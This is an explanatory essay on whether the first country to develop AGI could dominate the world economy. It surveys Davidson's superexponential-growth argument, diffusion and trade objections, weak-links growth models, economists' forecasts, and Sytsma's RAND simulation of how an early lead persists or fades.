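# Would the First State to Develop AGI Set the World's Economic Order, and What Could Prevent It?

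## What it would mean for one state to set the economic order

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do. What a country can produce has always depended on the number and skill of its workers. AGI would loosen that limit because a government or company could add workers by adding computers. Some analysts think the first state with AGI might grow so much faster than other states that they would have to follow its rules. Other analysts expect the lead to erode as rivals copy the technology, which is how most technological leads have ended.

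An economic order is the set of rules governing trade, technology, money and standards. It is de facto when states follow it because they would lose too much by staying outside, whether or not they agreed to it. American financial sanctions already work partly this way. A bank will usually observe a sanction that its country never endorsed, because the bank cannot do without dollars. The claim about AGI is that a lead in this one technology could give one state a similar and lasting hold over most of the world economy.

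### What counts as AGI

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, lists eight. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions require AI to match the typical worker in most professions, or the best human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks. One requires only that AI can automate AI research. Another, "transformative AI", is based on effects, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. An argument that the first state to develop AGI would dominate the world economy assumes much of its conclusion if it uses this last definition, because the definition already includes the growth.

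*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including reasoning and memory. This standard measures cognitive ability, so a system could meet it and still cost more than the workers it would replace, or be no use on a building site. Google DeepMind's AGI levels also leave out manual work, covering "a wide range of non-physical tasks" (quoted in Todd, *Do we already have AGI?*).

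A stronger definition of AGI makes dominance more likely because it removes bottlenecks. Suppose that a product takes ten hours of work and AI takes over nine of them at no cost. A worker can now make ten products in the time that one used to take, but adding more computers won't increase output further, because each product still needs an hour of human work. If AI takes over the tenth hour as well, people no longer limit output, and a country can expand as fast as it can build machines. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study that simulates a contest between two blocs, assumes this complete substitution. Sytsma's earlier paper, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), compares growth from assistive tools with growth from agents that work on their own and replicate themselves. A state that got the tools first would become richer, but the argument that it would leave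 everyone else behind mostly depends on it having the agents.

The disagreement came into the open in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Google DeepMind, which launched an institute that month to study what comes next, called AGI close (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test,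 and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. These results, though impressive, fall short of AGI if it has to cover essentially all useful work, including manual work.

Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same ambiguity in a contract. Their October 2025 terms, which the programmer Simon Willison sets out on his weblog, required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end with that verification or in 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates, according to *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

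Governments may not get a clearer signal than the companies had. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of rivalry between the United States and China by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight. Two states could then each believe they were first. Officials' beliefs matter, as exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) suggest. Participants advised the American government on how to respond to another country's AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined the technology. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

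### Output, leverage and rules

A state can have a large share of world output, leverage over particular countries, or the power to set rules that others follow, without having the other two. Discussions of AGI and power often fail to distinguish between them.

Output is the easiest to measure, and the best-known argument is about it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a leader could end up with more than 99% of world output. But a rich country that sells nothing its neighbours need and buys little from them cannot make them do much.

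A state has leverage over others when it controls something they cannot get elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot quickly replace. For example, the Netherlands accounts for roughly one per cent of world output but is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

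Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and a co-author estimate that American economic power rests on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. They also find that power rises disproportionately as a country comes close to controlling the whole supply of an input. The intuition is that a buyer can avoid a supplier with 60% of the market by turning to the other 40%, but has almost no alternative to a supplier with 95%. Leverage also differs between pairs of countries. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates it for each pair from how vulnerable each country is to a break in trade, and treats the contribution of economic size separately.

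A state needs more than control of one important product to set rules for other countries. ASML gives the Netherlands leverage in the chip trade but no general say over how other countries run their economies. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) attributes a dominant state's power to its ability to coordinate threats across unrelated dealings, so that a country that defies it on one matter can lose access to something else. Rules can also spread to countries that nobody threatened. An article in the IMF's *Finance & Development* (2026) gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. When the United States pressed European governments and firms to stop using Huawei's 5G technology, their withdrawal made it less attractive even to countries that Washington could not press directly, because a network becomes more valuable as more people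 adopt it.

### Two kinds of decisive advantage

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The obvious route to such an advantage is military, through weapons that nobody else can defend against. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a state might have such an advantage and never use it.

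Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time. The leader is the state or bloc that has AGI first, and the follower is one that does not yet have it. Better AI spreads further through the leader's economy, wide use brings experience and income, and the income pays for more equipment and better AI. Sytsma defines the advantage as a capacity for dominance, whether or not the leader has any political intention of using it.

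A decisive economic advantage could follow from a decisive strategic one, or grow out of a fairly modest head start. How fast the advantage might grow depends partly on compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) and on whether there is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. In an intelligence explosion, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) that is a few months ahead of its rivals could help to build a successor much further ahead. Sytsma's simulations also produce lasting dominance without an intelligence explosion.

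### The chain from a lead to an order

The claim that the first AGI state would set the economic order needs four things to happen in turn:

1. A technical lead becomes a growth gap.
2. The gap persists.
3. Other states come to depend on the leader.
4. The leader uses that dependence to set terms.

The claim fails if any one of its four steps fails. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance. Nobody has reliable numbers for these steps, but the arithmetic is a reason to be wary of arguments that establish the first step and assume the rest.

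For a growth gap to open, the leader has to use its AI in the economy. CNAS argues that a state would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks at a competitive cost, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), and very capable AI might help with its own deployment. Even so, the first state to develop AGI might not be the first to use it widely in its economy.

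Whether the gap then persists depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others through sale, imitation, leaks or theft. Followers can adopt what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. Davidson, who made the growth argument, finds diffusion the most convincing objection to it.

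A country that can feed, defend and finance itself has little reason to take orders from the leader, even if it lags ten years behind. It would be dependent if its hospitals, banks and factories ran on the leader's models and it had no tolerable substitute. The leader's power therefore depends largely on how good the second-best model is and on what the leader needs from other countries. No country makes advanced chips by itself, for example, so a smaller state could control something the leader cannot do without.

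Other countries could also come to depend on the leader's models before any economy took off, so dependence does not require a growth gap. American power over international payments comes from this kind of dependence. That power is considerable, but rivals of similar size can still retaliate or build alternatives, so it falls well short of one state dictating terms to the rest.

The last step is political. The leading state has to want to set terms, and other states have to believe that it would carry out its threats even though cutting off customers costs it money. It may also decide that rules will hold up better if others help write them, in which case it would still shape the order, but not alone.

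### States and the companies that build AI

Forethought and CNAS consider two candidates, the United States and China. Either could lead alone or at the head of a bloc, and Davidson thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that keeps AI chips, and later AGI, from authoritarian countries. CNAS thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community does not organise itself around that goal the way Silicon Valley does.

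The leading American models, however, come from companies rather than the government. These include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. Calling a country the "first AGI state" assumes that its government can decide what such companies release, who they sell to and on what terms. The government's interests can differ sharply from the companies'. American developers would compete to sell AGI services abroad, and the sales would raise American income while helping other countries catch up. Davidson points out that Washington would have to block many of these sales to stay ahead, and accept the lost income. A government that could not or would not block them might not gain much of a lead from having the first AGI developed in its country. The companies might even have more leverage than the state.

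### What the evidence can show

AGI in the demanding sense does not exist yet, so all the evidence about how it would affect the balance between states is indirect. Growth theory can show what follows from given assumptions, such as that a leader's share of world output must rise if larger economies grow faster, but not whether those assumptions hold. Davidson describes the post that makes this argument as speculative and tentative. A researcher can use a simulation to try thousands of combinations of assumptions and see which of them separate a passing lead from a lasting one. Because the researcher chooses the range of values for each assumption, the share of runs that end in dominance is not a probability of dominance. Sytsma's model also assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under control.

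Economic history shows how long earlier leaders stayed ahead and what they extracted from their position, though none of them had a technology that could replace human labour in general. Measurements of today's frontier models show how far behind the followers are and how quickly they catch up, but these models still leave much work to people. The recent conduct of the governments that control those models is the most direct evidence on the political step in the chain, because it shows whether they restrict access and whom they exclude. So far, though, these governments have acted with much less at stake than AGI would bring.

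Evidence on countermeasures has similar limits. States have shared technologies, pooled ownership and broken up monopolies before, and the records show which arrangements survived when their members' interests changed. It is harder to find a case in which one member had reason to think it would soon outgrow all the others combined.

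## The growth argument: could one country outgrow all the others?

In recent history, countries' output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. American output is about eight times British output, and that ratio would stay the same if both economies grew at the same rate. In his August 2025 post for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that AGI could break this pattern. If larger economies grew faster than smaller ones, the largest would take a rising share of world output until the other countries' shares were negligible. It could do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

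### Why growth might keep speeding up

A country can already invest its output in machines, but each extra machine adds less when the number of people running them stays the same. With AGI, it could also invest in labour, in the form of chips and robots. That labour would produce more output, which could buy still more labour. Some of the labour would do research, which makes every machine more productive. Davidson expects these loops together to make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

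He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so doubling its output doubles its growth rate. If k is 0.001, an economy of 60 units starts by growing 6% a year and an economy of 40 units by 4%.

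| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months after the last row, the formula gives the leader infinite output. No real economy can produce that, so the curve can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

The follower in this example reaches 60 units after eight years and four months, and it stays exactly that far behind in time. The gap in output still widens because each economy grows more in each successive eight-year period. Davidson makes the same point starting from today's growth rates. If two economies grow at 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and has over 99%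 of their combined output. The argument therefore works only if growth becomes very fast and the gap in years persists.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The two economies in the table don't trade or share technology. Davidson accepts that trade changes the result, because countries that trade extensively grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, it would face a bloc three times its size and its share would shrink. The leader or its bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

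Davidson thinks one country could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. If AI raised the American share as much as industrialisation raised Britain's, the United States would produce about 70%. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half. A bloc with more than half of world output can refuse to trade and still pull ahead, so it can hold out for terms that protect its lead. This threshold assumes that every country gets AGI at the same time. A country that was the only one with AGI could start pulling ahead with a smaller share of output, for as long as no other country had it.

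A leading country that isn't self-sufficient would hurt itself by refusing to trade. Without ASML's chip-printing machines, for example, the United States would have to work out how to build its own. Davidson replies that a break would hurt both sides. If output fell to a third of its former level everywhere, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%. If output doubles every year or faster, the setback would be short, and minor compared with the benefit of lasting dominance. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell.

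This reply works only if the damage is roughly equal. Suppose the leader's output falls from 60 units to 20, while the output of the other countries, which still have the chipmaking machines, falls from 40 to 27. The others would then produce more than half of world output, and the growth argument would favour them. A bloc that included the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment would be much safer than a country acting alone.

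### Copying the leader

Diffusion is the objection Davidson takes most seriously, and he gives several examples from AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Developers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

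He expects a lot of diffusion by default because of where the world's factories are. An American lead in AGI would give the United States abundant cognitive labour, but most workers, machines and raw materials would still be in other countries. American AI companies would earn the most by selling to those countries. An American AI system might, for instance, tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If Washington banned such sales, some customers might turn to Chinese competitors.

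Germans wouldn't necessarily get most of the benefit from production in Germany. A single American AI company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains, whereas competition between several companies might leave most of the gains with factory owners. American companies could also buy up foreign factories over time, or instruct their AI not to help anyone copy the technology. German output would then rise along with American output, but much of the income and control would be in the United States. A leader could become very powerful this way without producing 99% of the world's goods.

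A serious counterargument is that leaks and spying run at human speed. Engineers who buy a competitor's product need months or years to work out how it was made and build their own version. Suppose this takes two years. At today's growth rates, a two-year lag leaves a country's economy about 5% smaller than it would otherwise be. If output doubled every year, the same lag would mean a fourfold difference, and the copied product would probably be obsolete. Secrets might also be harder to steal, because once AI systems do the research, few people know them, and a company can watch its AI systems more closely than a whole industry of employees.

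However, followers would probably have their own AI or rent it from the leader. Designing something is easier with a finished example in hand, so AI that made invention a hundred times faster should also make copying much faster. The disagreement is then mostly about how good the followers' AI would be while change was fastest. A follower whose models were six months behind the leader's might be almost as capable, or far less capable if those six months included an intelligence explosion. Even then, it could recover if the explosion stalled before the leader had built most of its new factories.

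Blocking diffusion would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and cutting off other democracies would conflict with values that many Americans hold. Davidson suggests that an alliance against authoritarian countries might make the effort, as might a small group that had seized power in a coup. With obedient AI running the government and much of the economy, such a group could block any trade it disliked.

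### Fear of setting a precedent

A coalition that outgrew the rest of the world might then split, with some members outgrowing the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that the first bloc never form.

Davidson doubts this fear would stop them. Some would take the risk, as people who stage coups do, and AI might help members of the bloc make binding promises not to split. He finds two other replies more convincing. Democracies that united against dictatorships would have no similar reason to turn on each other. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

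The second of these replies does not help a coalition. On Davidson's figures, the United States produces about half of the American-led bloc's output. Its allies would have good reason to ask for guarantees before helping it outgrow everyone else.

### Space resources and a single company

Superexponential growth has to end. Once the leader had discovered most of what there was to discover, its growth would slow and followers could catch up. Davidson argues separately that the leader might stay ahead even then by claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could raise its output by a factor of a billion, if raw materials allowed. A leader with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources. Its lead would then no longer depend on better technology, so followers could not end it by copying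 that technology.

If countries claimed resources in space in proportion to their output, the leader would keep its share of world output but not increase it. To increase it, a country with 60% of world output would have to take a larger share of those resources, say 90%. An early start might make this possible, but the other countries would see what was at stake and try to prevent it, unless the leader convinced them that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson leaves open whether space is winner-takes-all. If it is not, a country would have to become dominant on Earth first.

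Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, which he thinks is unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate its research before its rivals did, then use its lead to buy most of the world's AI compute. Next, it would need more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and so on), which he values at about $400 trillion. It couldn't buy that much, even if it spent $1 trillion a year. But if it had $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month by building copies of itself, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

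Davidson's calculation depends on capital doubling every month, but he estimates that physical capital would double only about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that the company's best opportunity would come after an intelligence explosion, when better AI might make much faster doubling possible. His calculation also assumes that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow in the meantime and that the government doesn't intervene. The government would have strong security reasons to do so, since industrial capacity on this scale could become military power. But diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can refuse a sale more easily than a country can stop thousands of competing firms from selling.

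### Would AGI make growth explode?

All these cases assume that AGI makes growth superexponential, but Davidson notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. A common reason for doubt is that some tasks may be hard to automate, which could hold back the rest of the economy.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists, treat every task in the economy as essential. They call tasks that limit total output "weak links". The severity of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output finite. If AI provides unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

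(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. The paper puts cognitive work at a third of the economy and uses a σ of 0.3, at which automating all of that work would raise output by less than a fifth. Output would rise by 50% at a σ of 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75.

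These are one-off gains, but they could still matter in a contest between countries. At a σ of 0.3, fully automating 95% of the economy would raise output about 3.6 times. If the United States got this whole gain and no other country got any, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to about 55%, past Davidson's threshold. Its share would fall again as other countries automated the same tasks. Without superexponential growth, a leader would have to impose its terms before the others caught up.

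Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI automating research as well as production. If automation follows the pattern of the American private sector since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. If they do, growth eventually drops to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the paper assumes is 0.5% a year.

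The computer-industry case is close to Davidson's hyperbola. In the paper, Φ measures the strength of the feedback between output and ideas, and growth explodes when Φ is above 1. In a simplified, one-equation version of the model, a Φ of exactly 2 gives Davidson's equation. The computer-industry case has a Φ of 2.06, and the simplified version explodes after about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years because the weak links slow growth. This delay would give followers many more years to copy the leader.

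The historical data behind these simulations are weak. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks firms had automated in each period by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". They infer that machines in the private sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique by the blogger Bayesian Investor, argues that the model is too slow. It discusses a version whose fastest case reaches 13% growth by 2040, and predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier.

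*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic result. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

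In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the threshold for an explosion at 13% of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. Automating 8% would already double the long-run growth rate. Computer hardware research matters most, because automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods. But the 13% threshold assumes a σ of 1, which rules out weak links. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge this and call such bottlenecks important, but argue that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks fast enough. The two groups of economists therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about σ and the speed of automation.

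Bottlenecks could also slow AI research, and with it any intelligence explosion. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research tasks that only people can do take up a growing share of the cost of research until they determine its speed. An explosion also requires AI to become cheaper to run, so that the number of automated researchers can keep growing, because making a fixed number of them more capable is not enough.

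AGI in the demanding sense would leave essentially no weak links, so the weak-links model does not refute the claim that such AGI would make growth explode. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. The weak-links model mainly casts doubt on how soon such AGI will arrive. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep running kindergarten classrooms and rewiring old buildings for several decades at least. Physical work is also the obstacle in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), where human labour persists even with unlimited computing power if there is one essential physical task that no machine can do at any price. An AI that can prove theorems but can't wire a house might not give its owner the growth that Davidson describes.

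### What economists forecast

Most economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists and several other groups, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year, against about 2% in most comparable forecasts. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid-progress scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5%, with a range from 1% to 7%.

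The respondents cited ageing populations, the slow payoff from earlier technologies such as electricity, and the years needed to build power plants and data centres. Some pointed out that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they are less convincing for 2050, when robots would have been faster than people at nearly all industrial work for two decades. The models of full automation imply much faster growth than 3.5% in such a world, so the respondents must have expected other obstacles to persist, or doubted the models.

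People in the AI industry expect much faster growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of their predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect the economy to double in a year at some point in the 2030s. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call annual growth above 10% in the next 10–15 years "extremely unlikely" and suggest 4–5% as a baseline.

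Daron Acemoglu of MIT is much more pessimistic. He estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). But in July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's statement *We Must Act Now*, which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

Economic data don't yet show growth accelerating. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve staff, reaches a similar conclusion about productivity. This is weak evidence against Davidson, whose argument is about AI that can replace workers throughout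 the economy, including in manual jobs.

The forecasts show how much the argument depends on explosive growth. Suppose the United States starts with a quarter of world output and grows 5% a year while everyone else grows 2.5%. After 15 years, its share is about 32%. Even if it grew 10% a year, its share would be just under half. On any forecast in the economists' usual range, the United States could not outgrow the rest of the world within a generation, leaving plenty of time for the technology to spread to other countries.

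### What the equation leaves out

A theoretical argument like Davidson's can rule out some outcomes. A country with less than half of world output can't outgrow a united rest of the world that has the same technology, and no country can get close to 99% of world output unless growth becomes much faster than it has ever been. The argument also shows which quantities matter most, including the growth rate. If output doubled every year, a follower six months behind would have an economy about 30% smaller than the leader's, but if output doubled every month, the follower's economy would be 1/64 the size of the leader's.

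Theory can't supply those quantities. In the example with 60 and 40 units, the leader's output becomes infinite after 17 years. If k were a tenth as large, that would take 167 years, and nobody has measured k for an economy with AGI. Davidson and colleagues note that economists can observe some of what determines whether growth explodes, such as labour's share of income and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. But economists may learn little from early growth figures. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for 75 years a world that eventually automates everything looks the same as one that never does.

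Nobody can yet observe how quickly followers would copy an economy run by AGI, and the hyperbolic equation has no term for copying. To find out how fast followers would have to copy the leader to stop its share from rising, a researcher has to add copying to the model and vary its speed.

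## A simulation of when an early lead lasts

In the study that RAND published in February 2026, Sytsma simulated competition between two blocs, one of which starts with a lead of between three months and two years. After that, some forces shrink the gap, such as copying, and others widen it, such as the leader's ability to spend its extra income on more computers. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, varying the strength of these forces, to find out when the lead faded and when it grew.

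Unlike Davidson's argument, Sytsma's model doesn't depend on growth accelerating everywhere, because it tracks only the difference between the blocs' growth rates. A leader growing at 4% a year and a follower at 2% look the same in this model as a leader at 30% and a follower at 28%.

### Three gaps

The model tracks gaps between blocs in technology, deployment and hardware. Technology is how much a given amount of labour, human or artificial, can produce. Deployment is how much AI labour a bloc uses in its economy, and hardware is the computing capacity it has for running that AI. These gaps can change independently. In his summary of the study, Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which seemed to match the leading American models in January 2025. It narrowed the technology gap but didn't give China more data centres.

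Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. A gap of 0 means that they are level, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has a hundred times as much. Let x, z and h be the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and y the gap in income per person. Each year they change as follows:

Change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

Change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

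Change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start in each area, and they fade once the head-start period ends. If φ is 0.5, the leader's technology is 65% better than the follower's after a year.

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. A negative λ means the gap tends to close as the follower copies, licenses or builds what the leader has. For example, a λx of −0.14 would halve a technology gap in about five years. Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative, but he lets λx be positive. When λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

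The other terms link the gaps to each other:

- β is how much a bloc's technology improves through using AI. It multiplies the smaller of z and h because a bloc can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run.
- ρ is how much better technology increases deployment.
- τ is how strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back. It applies only when the leader's lead in deployment is larger than its lead in hardware.
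- μ is how much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware.

Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as factories. If investment responds quickly to better technology, y equals x + z, or x + h when hardware is scarce. If investment responds slowly, only 70% of that gap appears in income at first, and the rest follows as the leader builds more factories.

### How a lead can grow while rivals copy it

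Once the head start is over, a lead can still grow without an intelligence explosion if the links between the gaps are strong enough. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

βρ > λx·λz

The left side measures the strength of a loop that Sytsma calls the development flywheel, in which better technology leads to wider use and wider use improves the technology. The right side measures how quickly the technology and deployment gaps close by themselves. It is positive because both λs are negative.

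The condition follows from the equations. Suppose deployment has settled at the level where the push from better technology offsets the follower's catching up, so z = ρx/|λz|. For each unit of x, this deployment adds βρ/|λz| to the yearly change in the technology gap, while copying subtracts |λx|. The gap widens if βρ/|λz| is larger than |λx|.

When hardware is scarce, the condition becomes

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

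Here ρ drops out, because wanting to use more AI makes no difference without the chips to run it. Instead, better technology raises the leader's income, the leader spends some of that income on hardware, and more hardware lets it use and learn from more AI. A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader down but doesn't necessarily protect the follower, because the leader can afford to build the missing hardware sooner.

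Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases show how the conditions work. In the "scaling wall", advantages fade quickly and using AI does little to improve the technology. In the "development flywheel", they fade almost as quickly, but the gaps are strongly linked.

| Symbol | What it measures | Scaling wall | Development flywheel | Range in the 4,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λx | What the technology gap does by itself | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
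| λz | What the deployment gap does by itself | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | What the hardware gap does by itself | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from use | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Effect of technology on deployment | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Effect of income on hardware | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Effect of a hardware shortage | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

In the scaling wall case with plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is less than λx·λz at 0.0625, so the lead fades. It also fades with scarce hardware, where the figures are 0.0005 and 0.06. In the flywheel case, the lead grows because βρ exceeds λx·λz whether hardware is plentiful (0.81 against 0.04) or scarce (0.09 against 0.02). Copying alone would halve the flywheel's technology gap in about three and a half years, but the leader gains more by using its AI and reinvesting the income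 than it loses to copying.

In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful (0.08 against 0.0225), but it fades slowly when hardware is scarce (0.01 against 0.015).

The flywheel's gaps eventually double about once a year when hardware is plentiful and about every four and a half years when it is scarce. Each gap is a logarithm, so doubling it squares the ratio between the blocs. With plentiful hardware, a twofold lead would become fourfold after one year, sixteenfold after two and 256-fold after three.

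### What happened in the 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table. He based the range for λz on how quickly smartphones spread, and the range for λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from roughly current spending on computing to a wartime mobilisation. He found no precedent for β and ρ, so he let them vary from no effect to a very strong one.

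The next table shows how many runs had converging gaps and how many reached a hundredfold gap in income by year 20. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but had not reached a hundredfold.

| Head start | Converging, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Converging, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
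| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start made almost no difference to how often the gaps converged. It affects only the initial size of the lead, and the strength of the feedback determines whether the lead then grows or fades. Even a two-year lead fades if copying is strong enough, and a three-month lead can end in dominance if it isn't.

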